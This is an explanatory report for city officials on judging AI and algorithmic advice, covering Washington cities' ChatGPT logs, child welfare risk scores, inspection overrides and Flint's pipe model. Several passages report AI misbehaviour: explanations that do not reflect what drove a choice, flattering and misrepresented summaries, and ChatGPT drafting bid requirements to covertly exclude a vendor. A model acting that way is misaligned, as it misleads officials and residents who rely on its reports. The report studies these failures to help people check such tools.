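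These explanations can also mislead badly. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model that wrote the explanation, all five models that predicted its answer to a similar case were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

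Mayne and colleagues argue that tests that plant hints will become less informative as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed. Their own test also has limits for a city, since predicting a yes-or-no answer about a patient is much simpler than predicting a policy memo. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model's reasons can be informative on average and still leave out the influence that mattered in a particular case.

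Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test that officials can copy. Small open models chose among short profiles, then named an option they had ruled out and a fact that its profile lacked. Rastogi asked again after adding either a sentence that supplied the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, when only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected option, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the effect was not statistically significant in three other models, or when the first three had six options instead of four. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

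*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can also give different answers and explanations to identical input. A city that relies on written advice should keep the exact text, because asking again may not reproduce it.

A council can largely judge a language model's advice as it would a consultant's, by whether the argument is good. If a memo recommends cutting a bus route because of its cost, the council can check the cost and decide whether it is a good enough reason, whatever happened inside the model. But the council can only check what is in the memo. If a remark about the mayor's preference led the model to omit the evidence for keeping the route, every sentence in the memo could still be true. Faithful explanations, which give the reasons that actually produced the advice, matter more when a tool deals with thousands of residents, because staff will use its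 stated reasons to predict how it will treat the next resident.

### What officials have asked chatbots to do

New York agencies mostly report modest uses. City & State reported that one agency and at least four mayoral offices used ChatGPT in 2025 for tasks such as drafting emails and brainstorming interview questions. But a city's own list of uses may be incomplete, and public records from Washington State show much more ambitious ones.

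*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs that the newsrooms Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained, mainly from Everett and Bellingham. Most of the logs are mundane, but staff also used the chatbot for policy. One employee uploaded a draft tenant protection ordinance and asked what policy questions the city should consider. Planners in both cities asked for help updating their comprehensive plans, which guide development for years.

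Some of the output was invented, including false passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, a state law that does not exist and a reference to a nonexistent accounting document. Staff often caught such errors. Everett's council approved plan updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text and analysis, and the published plan does not appear to contain factual errors.

Flattery and misreading may be harder to catch. When an Everett employee asked for an analysis of how a zoning policy would affect a low-income neighborhood, the answer described the policy as "thoughtfully designed". In another case, ChatGPT sorted 29 public comments into a "high growth" group and reported significant concern about the pace of development. The employee who requested the summary read the comments and found that most supported more housing. A council member who saw only the summary would have thought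 that these residents were worried about growth. Developers have since replaced the models behind these logs, so the error rate may well be lower today.

*Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (Sanford, 2026) describes a more serious case that came to light later. An employee preparing a request for bids on new billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favor one company, VertexOne, and for one that would exclude a rival "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT supplied them without objection. At least 16 of the 350 final requirements matched its output word for word.

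VertexOne won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million, although its bid was about $1 million higher than the excluded rival's. It isn't clear how much the wording affected the result, because staff had already preferred VertexOne after demonstrations. The employee's motive is also unclear, and the city opened an independent investigation. Bid rigging is older than chatbots, but here the tool made it easier to disguise a preference as a neutral technical requirement, and anyone who read only the final document would have been unlikely to notice.

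Rochester Hills, Michigan, uses a language model to explain its budget to residents. Residents can ask a chatbot questions in plain English and give their views through polls and surveys, according to Govlaunch's *Rochester Hills, MI uses AI chatbot to gather resident feedback*. The city used the platform while considering a tax levy for pathways, and learned that residents cared more about safety near schools than its agenda reflected. Andrews (2026), in *New AI tool helps cities explain spending decisions*, reports that the software also summarized residents' comments for council and board discussions.

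This use is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Andrews's account relies on the chief executive of ClearGov, the company that sells the platform, and neither article gives an error rate for the chatbot or the summaries. ClearGov also intends the platform to help governments build support for budgets and tax increases. A resident who asks whether the levy is worth paying for should know whether the city set up the chatbot to inform or persuade her. After what happened in Everett, someone should also read a sample of the original comments before a summary goes to the council.

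### How a model should advise a city

These cases suggest what to ask of a model that advises officials or residents:

- It should separate facts, estimates and value judgments, so that readers know which parts they can look up and which they can reasonably reject.
- It should cite documents that a reader can open, with a page or section number.
- It should give the strongest case for each option that is still open, in terms that the option's supporters would accept.
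- It should state what new information would change its advice.
- It should leave political choices to the people whom voters or the law hold responsible for them.
- It should give officials and residents the same facts, even if it explains them at different lengths.

Developers have published rules that cover much of this. In the constitution it released in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic compares the model's role to that of "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant". The company asks Claude to "make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold" and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Claude should also avoid false balance and state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't like it. Anthropic wants the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer to be "reflective of the true reasoning underlying Claude's behavior".

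In February 2025 OpenAI added a rule against flattery to its equivalent document, the Model Spec. Under this rule, the facts in an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". The same version bars a model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The phrasing rule is easier for a city to test, because anyone can reword a question and compare the answers, but Anthropic's document is more useful on contested choices, because under it a model should make a case that the people who hold a position would recognize as their own.

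Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a city still has to check whether the models do. Both also let the organization that deploys a model change some of its default behavior. A city could instruct a chatbot to argue only for a tax levy, so council members should ask to see the instructions staff have given it.

The city is responsible for making sure that officials and residents get the same facts. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, argues for this in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing*. He once opened a new park expecting praise, but older neighbors told him that the basketball courts, which were noisy at night, were on their side. Detroit is now exploring tools that would let residents and officials ask the same questions about a place, such as how the air around one school compares with the air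 around others. With shared facts, neighbors can object to the location of basketball courts before the city builds them, although the facts won't settle where the courts should go.

### Which bus route to cut

Suppose a council has to save $900,000 a year and asks a model whether to cut Route 4 or Route 9. A poor answer might read:

> Route 9 should be discontinued. It is clearly the less efficient route, costing three times as much per trip as Route 4. Studies show that riders adapt quickly to service changes. This balanced approach will save $900,000 while protecting service for the vast majority of passengers.

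A good answer would be longer:

> Cutting either route saves about $900,000 a year (transit budget, page 31). Route 4 carries 1,200 trips each weekday and Route 9 carries 400 (September ridership count, page 4), so over 250 weekdays the savings are $3 a trip on Route 4 and $9 on Route 9. Last year's rider survey (page 12) estimates that 15% of trips on Route 4 and 70% on Route 9 had no other bus within half a mile, based on 300 Route 4 riders and 120 Route 9 riders. These estimates suggest that cutting Route 4 would leave about 180 trips a day without another bus, and cutting Route 9 about 280. The best argument for cutting Route 9 is that it keeps 800 more trips a day running for the same money. The best argument for cutting Route 4 is that fewer people would lose service altogether, because most of its riders can walk to another bus. Which matters more is for the council to decide. If a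 larger survey found that less than 45% of Route 9 trips had no other bus nearby, cutting Route 9 would be better on both counts. The files contain no cost estimate for running both routes less often, so the council may want to ask for one.

The poor answer's figures are correct. Its main fault is leaving out the riders who have no other bus, which nobody would discover by checking those figures. The word "efficient" also hides a value judgment, the assumption that the council wants the most trips for its money. A council that mainly wants every neighborhood to have a bus would rank the routes in the opposite order.

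The page numbers in the good answer let a council member or a Route 9 rider look up the same facts, whereas "studies show" doesn't identify a source. The good answer also gives the sample sizes, so readers can judge how far to trust the survey. With 120 riders, the 70% could easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction, so cutting Route 9 would leave roughly 250 to 310 trips a day without another bus. Allowing for the same kind of error, the figure for Route 4 would be at most about 230, so cutting Route 9 would still leave more trips without another bus.

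The council can see from the 45% figure what would change the advice. At 45%, cutting Route 9 would leave 180 trips a day without another bus, the same as cutting Route 4. Below 45%, the two aims no longer conflict. The poor answer has no such condition, and it ends with praise for its recommendation as "balanced".

Some council members may find the good answer evasive because it doesn't pick a route. But the model should pick one if the council has already decided which values take priority. If the city's adopted transit plan puts access to a bus ahead of total ridership, the model should recommend cutting Route 4 and cite the plan, since the recommendation would then apply the city's judgment rather than the model's.

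### What current models still miss

Newer models make fewer crude errors than the ones in the Washington logs, but they still have trouble with analytical work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

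*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. A city therefore can't assume that two models with similar benchmark scores will write equally good memos.

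On Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The tasks come from a research organization rather than a transit department, but these weaknesses are relevant to policy advice because both jobs involve finding what matters in a pile of documents. In the bus example, a model that struggles to pick out key findings might report every number in the survey without highlighting the one about riders with no other bus. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to grade its own memo is a poor substitute for a colleague's review.

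### Checks an official can run

The Florida League of Cities' *How Cities Can Use AI to Support Data-Driven Policy Decisions* advises officials to treat a model's output as a hypothesis and to decide in advance who will validate it. Most of the validation needs no technical skill, but it takes time, and people under pressure may not spend that time on an answer that already sounds right.

The official rewords the question several ways and asks each version in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. She removes any sign of which answer she or her boss prefers, and swaps the order of the options. A few matching answers are weak evidence that the model's recommendation is stable. If a model gives a different recommendation one time in five, there is still a 33% chance that five attempts will all produce its usual answer, and an 11% chance that ten will. Agreement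 also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

*Reversing the framing.* After asking which route to cut, she asks which to keep. If the model recommends cutting Route 9 and then recommends keeping it, the answer depended on how she worded the question. She can also ask for the best case against the recommendation. If that case includes an important fact missing from the first answer, such as that some riders have no other bus, the first answer was incomplete.

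*Changing the stated reason* is a version of Rastogi's test. If the model recommends cutting Route 9 because of its cost per trip, she changes that cost from $9 to $3 in a copy of the file, updates the figures behind it, and asks again. If the recommendation and the reason stay the same, cost probably didn't drive the recommendation. If the recommendation changes, cost probably played a part, though other factors may have too.

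She *opens the sources* and checks that each document exists, supports the sentence and is current. This would have exposed the nonexistent state law in Everett and MyCity's advice on cash, which rewording could not have reliably caught. When the source is a set of public comments, she should read some of them herself. The Everett employee needed to read only 29 comments to see that the summary was wrong.

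She should recompute the figures. For Route 9, $900,000 divided by 400 trips a day and 250 weekdays is $9 a trip. The route runs only on weekdays, but if the model had divided by 365 days, the answer would have been about $6.16, which looks just as plausible. With percentages, she should ask what the total includes. When New York's auditors asked this about MyCity, the city's claim of more than 95% accuracy did not hold up.

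## How officials respond to machine advice

Even after rewording the question, opening the sources and redoing the sums, an official must still decide how much weight to give the machine's answer. Some people follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias. Researchers call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion: people reject advice that is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the machine make a mistake.

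Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. People can also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A city inspector, for example, might overlook a blocked exit because the building has a low risk score.

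Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never look at the evidence against the machine's advice from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. A reminder to read the file might help the first group but not the second, who have already read it.

### Advice that fits what officials already think

Experiments with public officials have found less deference to machine advice than the pilots showed. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers an online task based on a system the police were developing. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose which of two locations to cover as the suspects fled. A mock AI system recommended one of the two locations.

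The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which location most would choose by instinct. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by highway. In the experiment, the researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the instinctive choice and whether it gave a reason.

The officers completed 294 scenarios. On a seven-point scale, their trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice matched police instinct and 4.9 when it did not. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. Giving a reason for the advice had no statistically significant effect on trust.

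Officers' trust in AI advice that contradicted their own view was 4.9, still above the middle of the scale, so the paper overstates its finding when it concludes that officers only trust advice that confirms what they already thought. The result on explanations is also uncertain, because the data are compatible with explanations raising trust by up to 0.4 points, about as much as agreeing with the officer did. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers who trusted the advice made better decisions.

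Prior beliefs are more worrying when they concern groups of people. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 members of the public saw a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this result and also varied the ethnic background of the person whom the decision concerned. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Tests of the tool alone can't detect this pattern, which is called selective adherence. If a tool flags 100 families in each of two groups with equal accuracy, the city still treats the groups unequally when officials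 act on 80 of the flags in one group and 60 in the other.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, or may have known which answer looked acceptable in a survey. Even if the scandal did make them more alert, a city shouldn't rely on that effect to keep its staff fair.

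These experiments also define automation bias narrowly, as following advice from an algorithm more than equivalent advice from a human. Someone who accepted bad advice equally often from both would show no bias under this definition.

### When a score surprises the caseworker

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child maltreatment and decided which to investigate. Some reports went at random to teams that could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of removal from home within two years.

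When the score matched their decision, caseworkers accepted it, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found mid-range scores frustrating, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

The screen also showed what percentage of children at each score were later removed from home, but caseworkers discussed only the score, which was less informative. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20, the top score, had a 35% chance. A score in the middle of the scale therefore meant a chance far below 50%, and even at the top score removal was less likely than not.

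When a score conflicted with their decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool, and they could always find a reason to dismiss the score because every model leaves something out. They thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it lacked context. They were often right about the context, because the model used no information from the current report and so could not account for a new injury. But some assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model did not use them.

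The score changed only two decisions. In both cases, the team had first planned not to open an investigation. One child had unexplained lacerations and a score of 16. The other had a score of 20 and was already the subject of an open report, so the team asked the colleagues handling that report to also look into the new allegation.

Across the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is so imprecise that a score of 20 could still triple the odds of an investigation compared with a score of 1. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

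Experience may also affect how closely officials follow machine advice. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined decisions at a child abuse hotline and found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the tool's scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. If this pattern is general, an agency with high staff turnover could rely more on its tool each year without anyone deciding that it should.

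### Which errors people correct

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would notice grades that the researchers had deliberately set wrong. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which parts of the answer were correct. The work deserved an 8 for some teachers and a 2 for others. The researchers randomly labelled the grades as coming from a colleague or from an AI system.

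| Grade shown | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the grade was too harsh, labeling it as the AI's increased the error teachers left uncorrected by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. When the grade was too generous, teachers left larger errors on average, whoever had supposedly given it, and the label made no statistically significant difference. In a benefits office, the equivalent of a harsh grade would be an error that wrongly costs an applicant money.

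The teachers deferred to the AI grader even though, on average, they rated it as less able than a human colleague and were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left a harsh AI grade standing when they thought the system was competent. But the teachers rated the system after they had graded the work, so some of the ratings may be justifications for the grades they had given. The experiment also used only one exercise, with a checklist that made the right grade easy to work out. Real errors are usually harder to spot, and time pressure and tiredness in a real office could make people either more or less deferential.

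A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a similar test with real families. Since August 2016, workers at the county's child welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have given. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

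Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation. They could respond differently to wrong scores because they also had information from the call itself and the family's records.

The result is encouraging, but most of the errors were small. The recalculated score is also just the model's output from correct data, which may not have been the right answer for the child. The study shows that workers noticed when scores didn't fit a case, but it doesn't show how many children were safer as a result.

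### Following advice and deciding well

A manager can't learn much about the quality of staff decisions from how often staff follow a tool's recommendations. In this invented example, three officials each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Official | Followed | Good advice rejected | Bad advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
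| Rejects 20 at random | 80 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Rejects 20 using knowledge of the cases | 80 | 5 | 15 | 90 |

The second and third officials follow the tool equally often, but one does worse than the tool alone and the other does much better. Trust is distinct from both how often officials follow a tool and how well they do with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a hotline worker can trust a score as an estimate of risk and still have a good reason not to investigate, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

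The best evidence on decision quality comes from a randomised trial in another Colorado county (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). The trial covered 4,681 reports of suspected child maltreatment. For a random selection of them, teams of about five workers could consult a score much like the one in Douglas County. Children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

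The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that they paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. A manager who judged this tool by how often workers followed it might have scrapped it.

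In a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors acted on the highest risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Fewer children were later the subject of another maltreatment report. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Rittenhouse (2026) reports that the tool used in Allegheny County reduced differences between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.

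Results across many counties are less impressive. Eiermann (2024) analysed more than a million investigations in 121 American counties and found that adopting such tools did not make later confirmed maltreatment less likely, though effects varied between counties. Part of the difference may come from the outcomes measured. An agency decides whether to confirm maltreatment, so a tool can change that number without changing what happens to children, whereas hospital records come from outside the agency. Counties that agree to a careful trial may also be more likely to introduce a tool carefully.

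### Why people rely too much and too little

The same person can give machine advice too little weight and still rely on it too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment underweighted AI predictions, yet put in less effort of their own when the AI was confident. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people underweighted the predictions mainly because they acted as if their own information was much more accurate than it was. This mattered more than any tendency to underrate the AI.

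In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better with them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments, which can lead to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half of the buildings in a district have a serious hazard. An inspector reads the file on one of them and puts the chance of a hazard at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A model that uses the same file also gives 75%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, combining them would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the model and the inspector used the same facts in the same way, the model's estimate adds no information, and she should stay at 75%.

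The type of task probably explains some of the differences between studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, such as detecting an engine fire, where someone could in principle check the answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned predictions of what people will do, where even a good model is often wrong. According to a review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, people are also more likely to defer when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis. A recommendation to investigate a family may therefore produce more deference than a summary of the family's history.

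Time pressure and complexity can also increase deference. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it as a group. A clerk working alone with one minute per file might behave more like the pilots, even when shown the same score.

Officials who have already made up their minds are more likely to reject advice they disagree with, as the Dutch police and the Colorado caseworkers show. An official with no prior view has less reason to reject the advice, which would fit the pattern among less experienced hotline workers.

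Users who keep seeing a tool make the same mistake come to rely on it less, but they can only see its mistakes if they learn how cases turned out. An inspector finds out the same day whether a building had the predicted hazard, but a child welfare hotline worker who decides against an investigation may never learn what happened to the child. She can go on trusting or dismissing the tool's risk score for years without finding out whether she is right.

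### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

An official who writes down her own assessment before seeing the machine's can't anchor on it. Teams in Douglas County did a version of this, discussing each report and reaching an initial view before they opened the score. The transcripts suggest that this protects independent judgement, perhaps too strongly, since teams mostly defended a decision once they had agreed on it.

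In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams had the score along with their other information, and the score seems to have changed what workers discussed. This timing might explain why that tool did more good, but the counties also differed in other ways, and no study here randomly varied when officials saw the score.

Even if recording officials' first judgement, before they see the score, doesn't change anyone's mind, it lets the agency count how often they change a decision after seeing the score and, where outcomes are known, check whether the changes were improvements. Without that record, a manager can't distinguish staff who agree with the tool from staff who simply copy it.

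### Prompts that slow the decision

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction to decision-support tools through prompts that make users reflect before accepting a recommendation. They expect this to reduce automation bias, but their argument is philosophical and draws on earlier experiments, so a city that adopts the idea should test it.

The effect of an extra step depends on whether officials must take it to accept a recommendation or to reject one. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, which made disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing with it. The Greek experiment suggests that a benefits office should instead ask officials to note the evidence before they accept a harsh recommendation.

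Prompts also take up staff time. Two extra minutes on each of 50,000 cases a year adds up to nearly 1,700 hours, about one full-time job. If staff learn to click through the prompts, the city will pay for those hours and get little in return, so it makes sense to use prompts only where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

### Training

Douglas County gave every caseworker three hours of mandatory training, which explained that the model's score used historical records and did not dictate a decision. Some caseworkers later admitted they hadn't read the training materials, and some did not know which records the model used or what the scores meant. Better training might have corrected mistaken beliefs about criminal records, but whether it would have changed decisions is less clear.

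General familiarity with technology doesn't seem to be enough. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but nothing suggests that confident users were better at catching errors. Megalokonomou is developing a course that teaches people to recognise when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) lists simple, low-cost interventions for future testing, so nobody yet knows whether they work.

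A more promising exercise would be to give staff past cases with known outcomes, including some where the score was badly wrong, and show them the result after each decision. Staff often don't get this feedback in their daily work.

### Withholding the score

New York's child welfare agency does not show its severe-harm scores to investigators or to the quality-assurance staff who review their work. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, the model that produces the scores runs on the tenth day of an investigation. It estimates the likelihood that the agency will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse of the child within the next 24 months. If several children are involved, the investigation's score is that of the child at highest risk.

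The scores determine only which investigations get a review, about 3,000 of the year's 50,000. Reviewers look for gaps in required documentation or practice. If they find any, they contact the field office and follow up until it has dealt with them. The agency does not use the scores to decide on services for families.

The model's score affects how much scrutiny the agency's own work receives, so an investigator can't treat a score of 40% as a reason to remove a child, or a low score as a reason to relax. A wrong score mostly wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a family with a wrongly low score misses a review that might have caught a mistake.

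Hiding the score doesn't remove all of its influence, because reviewers and any investigator who gets a call from the unit can still guess that the case is in the top 6%. Allegheny's hotline workers noticed when a score was plainly wrong, but people who can't see the score can't do that. Somebody else has to check the scores, for instance an analyst who compares a sample of them with the files.

The agency could reduce the guessing by mixing some randomly chosen investigations into the 3,000 without labelling them. This would also show whether high-ranked cases have more gaps than ordinary ones. To find out whether the reviews protect children, analysts could compare investigations ranked just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, but only one gets a review. Severe harm is rare, so the comparison would probably need several years of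 cases.

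## When to follow a recommendation and when to override it

Officials who can see a score sometimes disagree with it, and most cities let them act on the disagreement. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues interviewed 29 American inspection departments for *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), and every one gave inspectors the final say over which businesses to visit first. An override, meaning a decision to depart from the tool's recommendation, can correct a mistake or introduce one. Five questions help an official tell which is more likely:

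1. Is the disagreement about a fact or a value?
2. Does she know something the model lacks?
3. Is the case unlike the ones the model learned from?
4. What would each kind of error cost, and who would bear it?
5. Who has the authority to decide?

If an official finds no question of values at stake, no missing fact and nothing unusual about the case, she should follow the recommendation, provided the city has tested the tool and found it better than the process it replaced. Without that evidence, she has little reason to defer to the tool.

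### Working through the questions

Suppose an inspector wants to visit a school before 12 Mill Street, the invented apartment building with bad wiring, although the school has a lower score. She may think the model underestimates the chance of a hazard at the school, which a visit or a better record could settle. Or she may accept the estimate but believe that children should come first, and more evidence wouldn't resolve that. To tell which it is, she can ask herself whether she would still disagree if every estimate were exactly right. If she would, she disagrees with the city's priorities, and the same disagreement will come up at the next school. The department should decide once, for all schools, whether they come first, so that the order of visits doesn't depend on which inspector has the file.

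Officials easily mistake a rule of thumb for special knowledge. In 2016 an inspections department in a large American city gave its restaurant inspectors lists that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms. Glaeser and colleagues found that, among the restaurants inspectors visited, the algorithms' choices had over 50% more violations, weighted by severity, than the inspectors' own. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, and less than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly. They most often explained that the recommendations ignored distance, but an unvisited restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one they drove to next. They also believed that older businesses and seafood restaurants had more violations. In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude that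 inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve the department's other goals, but did not improve the results by doing so.

A model with years of records can usually measure a pattern such as "seafood restaurants are worse" better than a person can. An official adds more when she knows something that isn't in the data, such as that the stairwell at 12 Mill Street smells of burning. Similarly, one manager told the researchers that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier and fall behind on hygiene.

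Unusual cases are harder. If a landlord has converted a warehouse into 40 apartments and the city's records still list it as storage, the model's estimate means very little. But the inspector may never have seen such a building either, so her own guess deserves caution too. A phone call or short visit may be better than following or overriding the score.

An official overriding a recommended inspection list should require stronger evidence to drop a building than to add one, because a wasted inspection takes an hour or two, while a missed hazard could kill someone. But in a queue, moving one building up pushes another down, and the people this puts at risk may be tenants across town who never hear about the override.

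The last question is who has the authority to override a recommendation. An inspector can usually rearrange her own day, but changing the criteria for the whole list is up to the head of the department or the council, and sometimes a law or a court order has already set them. Flint, Michigan, set a model's recommendations aside in a well-documented case that raises all five questions.

### How Flint's model chose homes

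In April 2014 Flint began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it properly. The water corroded the pipes and exposed residents to lead for nearly two years. The state and federal governments eventually provided over $125 million to replace service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. But nobody knew which homes had lead or galvanised steel lines. The city had records on over 100,000 handwritten index cards and some annotated maps. Crews checked 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, and about a quarter of them had another material in at least part of the line.

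Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe the method they developed with the city:

1. A model made of many decision trees estimates the probability that each home's line is hazardous. The most informative inputs are the home's age, value and location.
2. A second model adjusts the estimates by voting precinct. Where crews have checked few homes, it pulls the estimate towards the city average.
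3. An inspection rule selects homes for a cheap check, favouring those where the result would teach the model most. A truck with a water jet and a vacuum hose can expose a pipe for as little as $250.
4. A replacement rule sends excavation crews to the homes with the highest probabilities.
5. Analysts add the results to the data and repeat the process.

The cheap checks were needed because the first crews had dug where they expected to find lead. In one early phase, they found it in 165 of 171 excavations, and a model trained only on homes like those would have predicted too much lead elsewhere. The city let the researchers choose a more representative sample for the checks, but they had less influence over which homes got new pipes because those decisions were politically harder. The results up to 2017 therefore also reflect the judgement of the officials who ran the programme.

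### What happened when the city set the model aside

For 2018, Flint hired AECOM, a national engineering firm, which did not use the model's predictions. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) gives the results before and after the change.

| Period | Homes checked | Lines replaced | Share | Empty digs per replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% | 2,605 / 6,228 = 0.4 |
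| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | 8,964 / 1,567 = 5.7 |

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, provide a way to turn these figures into money. Contractors received $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for an excavation that found nothing to replace, so:

cost per replacement = $5,000 + $3,000 × empty digs per replacement

That comes to about $6,300 through 2017 and $22,200 in 2018. The actual costs were lower in both periods because some checks used the cheaper vacuum method.

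### Had the easy pipes already gone?

The fall from 71% to 15% could have happened because the earlier crews had already replaced the pipes that were easy to find. In that case, any method would have done worse in 2018.

Later totals make it possible to test this. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) reports 9,736 replacements at 26,106 excavated homes by October 2020. Subtracting the figures through 2017 leaves about 3,500 hazardous lines among the 17,300 homes excavated afterwards. Even with a perfect list, crews would have found at most 3,500 lines in 10,531 digs, or 33%. Much of the fall in the share of digs that found hazardous lines was therefore unavoidable if the city was to dig that many holes in a year.

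But crews choosing at random among those 17,300 homes would have found hazardous lines about 20% of the time, and the 2018 crews found them only 15% of the time. The gap is approximate because the totals come from different counts that may not match exactly.

The locations of the digs explain why the crews did so badly.

| Area | Digs in 2018 | Hazardous lines found |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Ward, January to August | 163 | 156 (96%) |
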